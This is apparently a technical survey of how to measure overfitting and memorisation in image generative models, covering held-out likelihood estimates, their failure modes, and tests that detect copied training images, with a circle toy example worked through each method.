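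2. Draw a code $z$ from the prior and set a weight $w$ to 1.
3. Go to the next $\beta_t$ and multiply $w$ by $p_\sigma(x\mid z)^{\beta_t-\beta_{t-1}}$.
4. Move $z$ by a random step that leaves the current distribution unchanged (a Markov chain step).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $\beta$ reaches 1.
6. Run the whole procedure several times, average the final weights, and take the logarithm.

The average weight has the right expected value, $p_\sigma(x)$, however many steps the series has. Small steps prevent the wild variation in weights that ruins the simple method. The final estimate is the logarithm of this average, so it is too low on average, and the chance that it exceeds the true value by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$. Neal warns that a few runs can agree closely and still be badly wrong if none of them has found the important region.

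Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, applied the method to models of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using 10,000 steps and 16 runs per image. To check the accuracy, they used images generated by the models. The code that produced each image is known, so they could also run the procedure backwards from it, which gives an estimate that is too high on average. The two estimates differed by less than 2 nats for five of the six models and by about 10 for the sixth. This does not guarantee the same accuracy on real images, but the differences between models were in the hundreds of nats.

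The table shows their results for the three larger models, in nats per image. A *moment matching network* is a generator trained to match the statistics of real data. (The scores are positive because Wu and colleagues rescaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, where a density can easily exceed 1.)

| Model | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1,299 | 991 | 307 |
| GAN | 648 | 627 | 21 |
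| Moment matching network | 607 | 593 | 14 |

Many people suspected at the time that GANs produced sharp images by memorising them. Here the gap between the GAN's training and test scores was no larger than the uncertainty in its training score, and the two scores stayed close throughout training. The VAE overfitted far more but still modelled unseen digits much better. The gap measures overfitting and the test score measures the quality of the density, so an evaluator should report both.

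Wu and colleagues also found that the VAE's bound was too low by at least about 33 nats on training images and at least 165 on test images. During training, the bound on held-out images began to fall after 200 passes through the data, while the estimate from annealed importance sampling stayed steady. Most of the overfitting was in the encoder, but a developer who relied on the bound would have wrongly attributed it to the generator.

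The GAN's low score came from poor coverage. Among 100 of its samples, 37 were 1s and only one was a 2, but this imbalance explains little of the 364-nat gap between the GAN and the VAE. Getting the proportions of the ten digits wrong by a factor of ten lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. When Wu and colleagues used the sampled codes to reconstruct particular images, the GAN failed on some of them, including training images, because it was missing whole ways of writing a digit.

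Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, repeated the exercise with much stronger models. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.88, better than the 2.92 of the diffusion model DDPM++. But its test log-likelihood was equivalent to 7.27 bits per dimension, against 2.99 for DDPM++ and 8 for a model that has learned nothing. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Friedman and Weiss used only 500 steps and 4 runs, and it also depends on the added Gaussian noise. They give a more direct reason for the bad score, which is that when they searched for the code that best reproduced a given training image, the GAN usually produced a realistic picture of something else.

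### Why Parzen windows fail

Before evaluators of GANs adopted annealed importance sampling, most used a *Parzen window* estimate, which needs only samples from the model. As *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) describes, the evaluator generates a set of samples, centres a Gaussian on each one, averages the Gaussians to get a smooth density, and computes the log-likelihood of test data under it. The evaluator tunes the Gaussians' bandwidth on a validation set.

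This works well in one or two dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, every test image is far from the nearest sample even with a million samples, so the Gaussians have to be very wide to reach it. The estimate then reflects how close the samples lie to the test images on average rather than the model's likelihood. Theis and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to patches of only 6 by 6 pixels and found that a useful estimate would take an infeasible number of samples.

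The Parzen method also ranks models wrongly. Theis and colleagues grouped the MNIST training images into 10,000 clusters and built a generator that only output the cluster centres. It scored 313 nats, while real training images, which are perfect samples, scored 243 and a GAN scored 225. The cluster generator's true log-likelihood is minus infinity. It scores well because the centres are spread efficiently, so a new image tends to lie closer to one of them than to any of the same number of random real images. On the circle, likewise, a fresh point lies an average of 2.5 from the nearest of ten evenly spaced points, but 4.5 from the nearest of ten random points.

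Wu and colleagues used a million samples for each model, but the Parzen estimate still ranked two VAEs in the wrong order. It gave 351 for the larger VAE and 409 for the smaller one, while annealed importance sampling gave 991 and 705. A Parzen score cannot replace the model's own likelihood. A fitted density can still be useful in a test designed around its weaknesses, such as the feature likelihood divergence, which fits a density to samples in a feature space.

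### A model that copies 99 times in 100

Even an exact likelihood can miss copying almost completely. Theis and colleagues set out the reason in a short argument that builds on earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model $p$ and any other model $q$, and build a generator that draws from $p$ one time in a hundred and from $q$ the rest of the time. Its log-likelihood on any example satisfies

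$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big]\;\ge\;\log\big[0.01\,p(x)\big]=\log p(x)-\log 100$$

A mixture that draws 1% of its samples from a good model and 99% from another model $q$ has a log-likelihood per example at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below the good model's. This holds even if the samples from $q$ are all white noise or copies of training images.

For a CIFAR-10 image, 4.61 nats divided by 3,072 dimensions is 0.0015 nats, or 0.0022 bits, per dimension. The small Glow model's training and test scores differ by 36 times as much. The result is less strange in terms of compression. A compressor that uses the mixture needs at most 6.6 bits to record that an image came from the rarer component, while the image itself takes about 9,200 bits with a model as good as DDPM++.

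The circle has a single dimension, so the same 4.61 nats is a large loss there, but the calculation is easy to follow. Mix 99% near-copier with 1% fair sampler. Inside the ten short stretches, which cover a tenth of the circle, the density is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0991. Elsewhere it is 0.0001. The average held-out log-likelihood is

$$0.1\ln(0.0991)+0.9\ln(0.0001)=-0.23-8.29=-8.52$$

The fair sampler scores −4.61, so the mixture scores 3.91 nats lower. The pure near-copier scores minus infinity because its density is zero at nine in ten held-out points. The table gives the corresponding figures for all five generators.

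| Generator | Training points | Held-out points | Held-out points, after mixing in 1% fair sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sampler | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.61 |
| Copier | no upper limit | −∞ | −9.21 |
| Near-copier | −2.30 | −∞ | −8.52 |
| Half-coverage sampler | −∞ | −∞ | −6.56 |
| Noise generator | −∞ | −∞ | −9.21 |

Without the mixing, held-out likelihood rejects all four faulty generators but cannot rank them. With the mixing, the copier and the noise generator get exactly the same score, although one produces perfect data points and the other only rubbish.

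Comparing training and held-out scores recovers some of the lost information. The near-copier mixture scores −2.31 on the training points and −8.52 on held-out points, and this gap reveals the copying. (A more precise version retrains the model without a particular example and measures how far that example's likelihood falls.) But the gap closes if $q$ outputs mirror images of the training pictures, because its narrow peaks then sit on the mirrored versions and add nothing to the density of the originals. In that case 99% of the samples are still copies by any reasonable standard, but only a test on the samples would find them.

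A real network is unlikely to learn such a mixture by accident. But because such a mixture is possible, no held-out log-likelihood, however good, guarantees that more than a small share of the samples are new or even recognisable.

### Why unfamiliar data can score higher

Likelihood can fail badly as a way to recognise data unlike the training set. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. The model gave 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Lower values mean higher likelihood, so the unfamiliar images were over 2,000 nats more likely per image. An autoregressive model and a VAE behaved in the same way. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

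Part of the explanation is the identity at the start of this section, applied to data from another source $Q$. As *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) points out (OOD stands for out-of-distribution),

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\log p(x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)-H(Q)$$

Unfamiliar data have a large divergence from the model, which lowers their score, but if they are simple they also have low entropy, which raises it. House numbers on plain backgrounds vary less than photographs of animals, so a model trained on the photographs can give the house numbers a higher score.

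A model can give a high density to images it never generates, because density is probability per unit of volume, and a small enough region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. For 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values, the density is highest where all the values are zero, and the log-density there is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical draw. Yet typical draws lie about 55 units away from that point, and in practice no sample would ever fall near it. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that the unfamiliar images also lie in regions with high density but almost no probability. The paradox can therefore arise even for a model that has learned its own data perfectly, as *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

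Newer results suggest that simplicity also drives the scores within a single dataset. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density that different models gave them, and compared each ranking with the images' compressed file sizes. The rank correlation between high density and small file size was 0.90 for the autoregressive PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They then trained models on only one image, which the models' own scores placed as the most complex in the training set. The rankings barely changed for one autoregressive model (correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 with the fully trained version at two stages of training) and remained similar for Glow (0.89 and 0.84). DINOv2 was an exception, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

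The likelihood of a single image thus largely measures how plain it is. Averages over a training set and a held-out set are still comparable if both sets come from the same source, since both then contain the same mixture of plain and busy images. If the sources differ, a gap between the averages may have nothing to do with overfitting.

### The gap in denoising error at each noise level

The denoising loss of a diffusion model averages over many noise levels, and overfitting is not spread evenly among them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured it level by level. At each noise level $\sigma$ they compare the model's error on validation images with its error on training images:

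$$G(\sigma)=\frac{E_{\text{val}}(\sigma)}{E_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}-1$$

Kaiser and Kollmann call $G$ the *relative generalization gap*. $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{val}}$ are the mean squared errors when the model recovers clean training and validation images from noisy ones in a single pass. For example, errors of 10 on training images and 12 on validation images give a $G$ of 0.2. They used 8,192 images at each of 64 noise levels, from 0.002 (almost no noise) to 80 (almost pure noise). They gave each image the same noise pattern at every level and for every model, which removes one source of random variation from the comparisons.

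They tested well-known diffusion models on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap between training and validation error was largest at intermediate noise levels and dropped sharply on either side. It grew with training time and model size, and was larger for the small CIFAR datasets than for ImageNet. After enough training, validation error at the intermediate levels began to rise while training error kept falling. ImageNet's validation images differ somewhat in content from its training images, which could account for part of the gap on ImageNet but would not easily explain why the two errors moved in opposite directions.

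Kaiser and Kollmann explain the peak with a toy model in which training and validation points alternate around a circle. At high noise, the best guess for any noisy point is the average of all the training points, which is equally wrong for both sets. At low noise, the point has hardly moved, so an imperfect model returns something close to its input, which is about equally right for both. In between, the model pulls each noisy point towards the nearest training points, which is correct if it started as a training point but wrong if it started as a validation point midway between two of them. Blurring the denoiser to imitate a real network's errors shrinks the gap, as does adding training points to the circle.

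The toy model also suggests that dividing the data into more classes should widen the gap, because each class then has fewer examples. Kaiser and Kollmann tested this by retraining a CIFAR-10 model with different numbers of classes, and the gap grew with the number of classes, mostly at the higher noise levels. Models that take detailed text prompts should have the same problem, though the experiments cover only class labels.

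Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found a similar peak in a related family of models, which generate images by moving along nearly straight paths from noise to data. They tried to distinguish training images from unseen ones using the model's prediction errors, a task known as *membership inference*. This worked best at the exact midpoint between noise and image, even though the overall gap between training and validation loss was small. Plain images have low errors whether or not the model trained on them, so they divided each error by the image's compressed file size. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this correction raised the share of training images they could identify by up to 45%.

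Evaluators of diffusion models should therefore report the loss at separate noise levels as well as the overall average. On 64-pixel ImageNet, measuring one level takes about four minutes on a single GPU. Measuring all 64 would take over four hours, roughly as long as computing one FID for the largest model in the study, but a coarse sweep is enough to locate the peak.

### What held-out likelihood detects and misses

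Held-out likelihood is very sensitive to missing coverage, because a single held-out example to which the model gives almost no probability can pull down the average. It is just as sensitive to narrow peaks around the training points, unless the model also spreads a little probability over the space between them. It depends far less on how typical samples look. Wu and colleagues could see no difference in quality between digits from two GANs whose test scores were almost 300 nats apart, and the mixture argument shows that models with similar scores can also produce samples of very different quality.

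The held-out score can also keep improving while the samples become less new. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces and generated images from both with the same random noise. Early in training the two models produced nearly identical faces, which suggests that both had learned what faces have in common. Well before the test loss reached its minimum, the outputs began to drift apart, and each model's faces took on features of its own training examples. A standard check for copies, which flags an image if its nearest training example is less than a third as far away as the second nearest, flagged fewer than one image in a thousand at any stage. Stopping training at the lowest test loss, the usual rule, would have kept a model whose samples had already begun to drift towards its training examples.

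## Testing for copies of the training data

Garnier-Brun and colleagues checked for copies by measuring how close each sample lies to the training examples, without using the model's probabilities. Many tests work this way, differing mainly in how close a sample must be to count as a copy. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) calls such comparisons the gold standard for detecting memorisation, but notes that they need the full training set, which few outsiders have.

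### Looking at the nearest training examples

The simplest test is to show a few samples beside their nearest training images and look for resemblance. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) does this for generated faces, showing the ten nearest training images for each sample, and cites the visible differences as a sign that the model is not prone to overfitting.

Inspecting nearest neighbours only works if the search finds the right training image. Theis and colleagues cropped a 28 by 28 pixel corner from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then shifted some of the crops slightly. A two-pixel shift was barely visible but enough to change a crop's nearest neighbour, and such a change is more likely in a larger training set. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* shows that mirror-flipping a face has the same effect. If a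 model stores slightly altered training images, the search can therefore return unrelated pictures and the model passes the inspection.

Searching in a suitable feature space reduces this problem, but a page of pictures still shows very few samples. If 1% of a model's output is copied, a page of 20 samples contains no copies 82% of the time.

### The one-third rule

A common way to automate the inspection is to compare a sample's distance to its nearest training example, $d_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $d_2$. The sample counts as a copy if

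$$\frac{d_1}{d_2}<\frac{1}{3}$$

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule from Yoon and colleagues, who found that the threshold of one third matched people's judgement of what counts as a copy. Gu and Du's team trained a diffusion model on subsets of CIFAR-10 and counted copies among 10,000 generated images. With all 50,000 training images, they found no copies at any point in training. With 1,000 images and ten times the usual number of passes through the data, over 90% of the generated images were copies. Giving the full 50,000 images random labels, which carry no information, raised the share of copies from zero to more than 65%.

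The rule does not include a baseline, and the circle example shows why it needs one. A point at distance $t$ from its nearest training point is $10-t$ from the second nearest, so the rule flags it when $t$ is below 2.5. Fresh points are equally likely to lie at any distance from 0 to 5, so the rule flags half of the fair sampler's output. It flags the same share of the half-coverage sampler's output, all of the copier's and near-copier's, and none of the noise generator's.

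The rule is much safer in high dimensions. Suppose that the training points are scattered at random with roughly even density around a fresh point. The nearest one is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second nearest. A ball with a third of the radius has $3^{-d}$ of the volume in $d$ dimensions, so this is the chance of a false alarm. It is one in 3 on a line, one in 9 on a plane and one in 59,049 in ten dimensions. (On the circle it is one in 2 because the training points are evenly spaced.)

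False alarms therefore cannot explain Gu and colleagues' high figures. They also shrank the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, and the largest training set that a model could almost entirely copy grew from about 1,000 images to about 8,000. Smaller images have fewer dimensions, which makes false alarms more likely, but even points placed randomly on a line would produce them only a third of the time, not 90%.

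In high dimensions, the rule rarely flags a fresh point by mistake, but it misses partial copying. In 20 dimensions, a fresh point has about a one-in-a-million chance of lying less than half as far from its nearest training point as from its second nearest. A generator that consistently produced such samples would clearly depend on individual training examples, yet the rule would miss most of them. Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw something similar when their samples drifted towards the training faces without triggering the rule.

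Duplicates in the training set also cause the test to miss copies. *Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) explains that if ImageNet contains two versions of an image, a copy of it lies about equally far from both, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1. The paper removes near-duplicates before applying the test. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) note in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the images diffusion models memorise tend to be either isolated or repeated in the training set, so without deduplication the test misses many of the copies that are most likely to occur.

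Thresholds vary between papers, so their percentages are not always comparable. *Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* flags a sample if $1.82\,d_1<d_2$, which is a threshold of about 0.55 on $d_1/d_2$. In ten dimensions, this would flag about one fresh point in 400. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a threshold of 1/9 on squared distances, which is equivalent to 1/3 on unsquared distances. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) also squares the distances but does not fix a threshold. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tries five thresholds from 1/6 to 2/3, which shows how much the choice matters.

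*The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) states that memorisation has no unique operational definition. The trends it reports also held at stricter thresholds. On CIFAR-10, it had to choose the second-nearest neighbour from the same class, because the second-nearest image to a generated car was sometimes a deer, which disturbed the measurement.

The rule is still widely used. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies it to models trained on 4,096 greyscale faces. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) adapts it to a model that generates discrete tokens, treating each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image as a token. The paper also uses a second test, which counts a sample as a copy if a large enough fraction of its tokens match those of one training image. By both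 tests, the model copied more when trained on fewer images.

### Similarity thresholds

Another approach is to compute the similarity between a sample and its nearest training image in a copy-detection feature space such as SSCD, and call the sample a copy if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Marion and Wu used a threshold of 0.6. Near-duplicates in the training set don't distort this test, because it doesn't use the second-nearest neighbour.

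Similarity scores do not fall into two clear groups. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses two cut-offs, counting samples above 0.9 as memorised and those below 0.5 as new. The model it tested had trained on CIFAR-10 plus 50 extra copies of each of 100 chosen images, which encourages copying. Of 25,000 samples, 2,881 counted as memorised and 5,104 as new. The other 17,015, more than two thirds, fell in between, and the paper dropped them from its experiment. A single cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9 would have labelled every sample, but the share counted as copies would have depended mostly on where the cut-off was set.

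Different distances can also find different copies. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) searched for memorised images in the output of two CIFAR-10 generators, once with SSCD and once with a calibrated pixel distance, which adjusts for how close a sample's other neighbours are. The two searches gave very different results, so people labelled the closest 250 or 300 matches from each. This is a sensible way to find as many copies as possible, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of copying, because nobody checked the remaining samples.

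### Authenticity

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, proposed a cut-off that adapts to the density of the data. They imagine a generator that produces something new with probability $A$ and otherwise outputs a training example with a little noise. The *authenticity* score estimates $A$ in three steps:

1. Find the training example nearest to the sample.
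2. Find the distance from that training example to its own nearest neighbour in the training set.
3. Call the sample unauthentic if it lies closer to the training example than that neighbour does.

The score is the share of samples that are authentic. On the circle, neighbouring training points are 10 apart, and every point on the circle is within 5 of a training point. Every sample from the fair sampler is therefore unauthentic, so it scores 0, the same as the copier. The noise generator's samples are 20 away from everything, so it scores a perfect 1.

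Even spacing makes this an extreme case, but the problem remains with random data. The test in effect checks whether a sample and its nearest training example are each other's nearest neighbours. For a fresh point among randomly scattered points, the chance of this is 2/3 on a line and 0.62 on a plane, and it approaches 1/2 as the dimension grows. Alaa and colleagues expected a large training set to make the test decisive, but the chance does not depend on the number of points. A perfect generator should therefore have an authenticity between about a third and a half.

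One paper interpreted a score of 0.4 for a generator of COVID-19 patient records as meaning that 60% of patients might have personal information exposed. But a generator that copied nothing would score about the same on randomly scattered data, so a score of 0.4 may not indicate copying. Patient records are not scattered evenly, so their baseline could differ, but an evaluator can measure it by computing the same score for held-out records. A generator that scores well below that baseline may be copying.

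Comparisons between generators are more reliable than single scores. Alaa and colleagues re-examined 16 entries to a competition for synthetic intensive-care data. The winning entry, which simply added Gaussian noise to the real records, was among the least authentic, even though it did well on fidelity and coverage. *TVineSynth* (2025) also uses the authenticity score to assess synthetic tabular data.

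An evaluator can also get a baseline from the training set alone. *PRIVET* (2025) measures the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbour among the others, then fits an extreme-value distribution, a standard model for the smallest or largest values in a set, to the shortest distances. This works without held-out data because, when training examples are independent draws, the distance from one of them to the rest behaves almost like the distance from a fresh point. Duplicates in the training set would distort the baseline. The paper also warns that a bad score is evidence of a leak but a good score does not prove there is none, since the result depends on the chosen features and distance measure.

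### The three-sample test

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) proposes a test of whether $m$ generated samples lie systematically closer to the training set than $n$ held-out examples do.

1. For each generated sample and each held-out example, find the distance to the nearest training example.
2. Sort all $m+n$ distances and rank them from 1 (the smallest) upwards.
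3. Add up the ranks of the generated samples and subtract $m(m+1)/2$. The result, $U$, is the number of pairs, out of all $mn$ pairs of a generated sample and a held-out example, in which the generated sample lies farther from the training set.
4. Convert $U$ to a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a perfect generator:

$$z=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

This is the Mann-Whitney test, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers without assuming a shape for their distributions. $U/mn$ estimates the chance that a generated sample lies farther from the training data than a fresh real example. A strongly negative $z$ indicates copying, and a strongly positive one means the samples are too far from the data. The formula is accurate when both sets have more than about 20 members.

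On the circle with 100 generated samples and 100 held-out points, $mn/2$ is 5,000 and the denominator is 409.

| Generator | Chance that a sample lies farther away than a held-out point | Expected $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sampler | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | −12.2 |
| Near-copier | 0.05 | −11.0 |
| Half-coverage sampler | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noise generator | 1 | +12.2 |

The near-copier's figure follows from its average distance of 0.25. Held-out distances are uniform between 0 and 5, so on average one in 20 is smaller than the sample's distance. Unlike the one-third rule and authenticity, the test passes the fair sampler and flags both copiers.

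The score $z$ measures how strong the evidence is, not how much the model copies. With 1,000 points of each kind instead of 100, the near-copier's score would be −34.8, although its behaviour would be the same. Evaluators should report $U/mn$ as well.

Rare copying is hard to detect this way. If a generator copies 10% of the time and otherwise samples fairly, the chance in the table is 0.45. The expected $z$ is then −1.2 with 100 generated and 100 held-out points, and reaches −3.9 with about 1,000 of each. If the generator copies 1% of the time, even 10,000 of each give −1.2. Generating more samples does not make up for a shortage of held-out data. Meehan and colleagues' bound on the error in $U/mn$ depends on $mn/(m+n)$, which is always smaller than both $m$ and $n$.

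Copies and poor samples can also cancel out. A generator that alternates between the copier and the noise generator has a chance of exactly 0.5 and passes. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells by clustering the training data, compute $z$ separately in each cell, and combine the results:

$$C_T=\frac{\sum_{\pi} P_n(\pi)\,z_\pi}{\sum_{\pi} P_n(\pi)}$$

Here $z_\pi$ is the score in cell $\pi$ and $P_n(\pi)$ is the share of held-out examples that fall in it. The sums leave out cells that contain too few generated samples. Because $C_T$ is an average, a cell full of copies can offset a cell full of poor samples, so the individual scores are also worth checking. For a VAE trained on MNIST digits, one cell scored −8.54 and another +3.30.

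Meehan and colleagues first tried the test on *two moons*, a two-dimensional data set of interlocking crescents. Their generator placed a Gaussian on each of 2,000 training points, and they varied the Gaussians' bandwidth from nearly 0, which gives pure copying, to far too wide. $C_T$ was close to 0 at the bandwidth with the best held-out likelihood and moved sharply away from 0 on either side. FID and two other common measures barely changed as the bandwidth shrank below that value.

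Meehan and colleagues also ran an older test, which pools equal numbers of training and generated points and checks how often a point's nearest neighbour is of the same kind. It detected copying on the moons, though less sensitively. It failed on MNIST because they had generated 10,000 samples and so could use only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and most of the copied images were missing from that subset.

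$C_T$ performed better on MNIST, with distances measured in a 64-dimensional feature space, though it wrongly gave a slightly negative score to the Gaussian generator with the best likelihood. For VAEs, $C_T$ ranged from negative for large models to positive for small ones, whereas the gap in their likelihood bound did not change. VAEs that scored near 0 also had the best bounds on held-out images.

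Their largest experiment tested BigGAN, a strong image generator at the time, on three ImageNet classes: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. Developers can restrict BigGAN's random inputs to moderate values, which improves its images but reduces their variety. $C_T$ stayed well below 0 until this restriction was nearly removed, which suggests that the samples were too close to the training images.

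The evidence here is weaker. ImageNet provided only 50 held-out images per class, so each class had just three cells, and for schooners the copied and poor cells were hard to tell apart by eye. The shift in content between ImageNet's training and validation images would also lower the score. Restricting the inputs favours typical images, which may be closer to the training data without being copies.

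Simpler versions of the comparison are common. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) divides each sample's distance to the nearest training example by its distance to the nearest held-out example, so a ratio well below 1 suggests copying. The training and held-out sets must be the same size for this ratio, so the paper equalises them. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) instead compares each training example's distance to the nearest validation image with its distance to the nearest sample. This shows which training examples the samples cluster around.

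### Copying one training example at a time

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, point out that clustering may not separate the copies from the poor samples. They define copying for each training example separately. Let $p$ be the true distribution and $q$ the generator's. A sample is a $(\lambda,\gamma)$-copy of a training example $x$ if it lies in some ball $B$ centred on $x$ for which

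$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma$$

In words, the generator's samples fall in a small region around the training example at least $\lambda$ times as often as real data do. The limit $\gamma$ keeps the region from being so large that the test just detects an overrepresented kind of data. The *copy rate* is the share of generated samples that are copies of a training example.

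On the circle, the near-copier has ten times the true density around each training point. With $\lambda=5$ and $\gamma=0.02$, the copier and near-copier have a copy rate of 1 and the other three generators have a rate of 0. With $\lambda=20$, the near-copier's rate drops to 0. With $\lambda=2$, the half-coverage sampler would count as a copier, since it has twice the true density on its half of the circle. The definition is exact, but the user still has to decide how much concentration counts as copying.

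Under this definition, poor samples elsewhere cannot offset copies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this on the moons dataset with a generator that mixed slightly blurred copies of 20 of its 2,000 training points with draws from a noisy version of the true distribution. Their method detected copying at every level they tried, from 10% to 40% of samples, and did not flag a perfect generator. Meehan and colleagues' test never detected the copying without cells. With 5 or 10 cells, it detected copying only when copies made up 40% of samples, and with 20 cells only at 30% and above, even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues judged it by the cell with the strongest evidence of copying.

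The method needs only the training set, with no held-out data. To estimate the probability of a small ball, it estimates that of a larger ball with the same centre and scales it down according to the intrinsic dimension of the data. This fails if the distribution changes abruptly at small scales, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that on such data no method can be guaranteed to detect copying from a limited training set.

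The test also requires a number of generated samples that grows with the square of the number of training examples, which means billions for CIFAR-10. Because the definition of copying depends on distance, a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images, or turns them black and white, has a copy rate of 0.

### Counting repeats

Evaluators who have only samples can still look for repeats. A generator that picks at random among $N$ distinct outputs repeats itself at least once in $M$ draws with probability of about

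$$1-e^{-M^2/2N}$$

This is the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance that two share a birthday. A copier of 50,000 images has an even chance of repeating an image after about 263 draws. The copier on the circle, which has ten outputs, has a 49.6% chance after four draws.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this into a test for images. Because images seldom repeat exactly, they had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch of samples, then checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. Two GANs trained on over 200,000 celebrity photographs had at least an even chance of a repeat in a batch of about 400, which suggests at most about 160,000 distinct faces. A third GAN needed a batch of 1,000, which suggests about a million. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed batches of only 50 for cars and frogs, and 500 for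 aeroplanes.

Arora and Zhang found that the repeated images were clearly different from their nearest training images, so the GANs were producing a limited range of new pictures rather than copying. Repeats are evidence of poor variety, but finding out whether copying is the cause requires checking them against the training set. The test also misses a model that outputs a copy of each training image once. It does not work well on blurry samples, such as those from the VAE they tried, because people cannot tell whether two blurred faces are the same. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time, the test will find repeats quickly even if the rest of its output is very varied.

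Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, looks for repeats among the generated images as well as measuring their distances to the training data. For each diffusion model, Pham generated four times as many images as it had trained on, then found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images and among the other generated images. Both sets of distances had two peaks, and the valley between the peaks gave a natural cut-off for a close match. Some images had close matches among the generated images but none in the training set. These repeats were most common at training-set sizes between those where the model copies and those where it generalises. Doubling the number of generated images revealed more of them.

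### Searching inside the model

An evaluator with access to the model can test for memorisation that does not show in its samples. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* takes a real image and searches for the random input that makes the generator reproduce it as closely as possible. If the generator reproduces training images more accurately than held-out ones, it has memorised something about the training images. The paper compares the median errors on the two sets and uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether both sets of errors could come from the same distribution.

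The method detected clear memorisation in generators trained to map a fixed random input to each training image. With 128 training images, the median error was 97% lower on training faces than on held-out ones. With 8,192 it was 17.5% lower, and with 26,000 the difference was no longer significant. For three GANs trained on the same 26,000 faces, the errors on training and held-out faces differed by at most about 2%, consistent with chance.

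The search can fail, so evaluators should first check that it can recover images the generator produced. For one GAN, the success rate on training images rose from 68% to 98% when the search had ten attempts per image. For another GAN, trained on images of bedrooms, the search could not recover even the GAN's own samples.

*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for diffusion models that adds some noise to a generated image, lets the model remove it, and repeats this hundreds of times. If the model has memorised particular training images, the image tends to drift towards one of them and stay there. At one stage in training a model on small greyscale faces, 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies, but after 500 rounds more than 30% were. The method also recovered training images from models whose ordinary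 samples contained no copies.

Some images settled instead on pictures that matched no training image, especially early in training, so settling alone does not prove memorisation. The result also does not mean ordinary users will see copies. The result matters most when someone with the model's weights could try to extract private or copyrighted images.

### Requirements and blind spots

| Test | Training set | Held-out data | Other requirements |
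|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | Yes | For a baseline, above all in low dimensions | Deduplicated training set |
| Similarity threshold | Yes | To set the threshold | Features suited to finding copies |
| Authenticity | Yes | To interpret the score | None |
| Three-sample test | Yes | Yes | At least about 20 held-out examples per cell |
| Copy rate | Yes | No | A very large number of samples |
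| Repeat count | No | No | Sharp samples |
| Latent recovery | Yes | Yes | The model itself |

Most of these tests pass a generator that produces unrealistic samples, because those samples are not copies of the training data. The noise generator scores perfectly on the one-third rule, authenticity and the copy rate, and only the three-sample test detects that its samples are too far from the data. None of the distance tests penalises the half-coverage sampler for leaving out half the circle. Meehan and colleagues therefore add a separate check of whether each cell receives its fair share of samples. With the circle divided into two halves and 100 points of each kind, the half-coverage sampler fails that check by about eight standard deviations.

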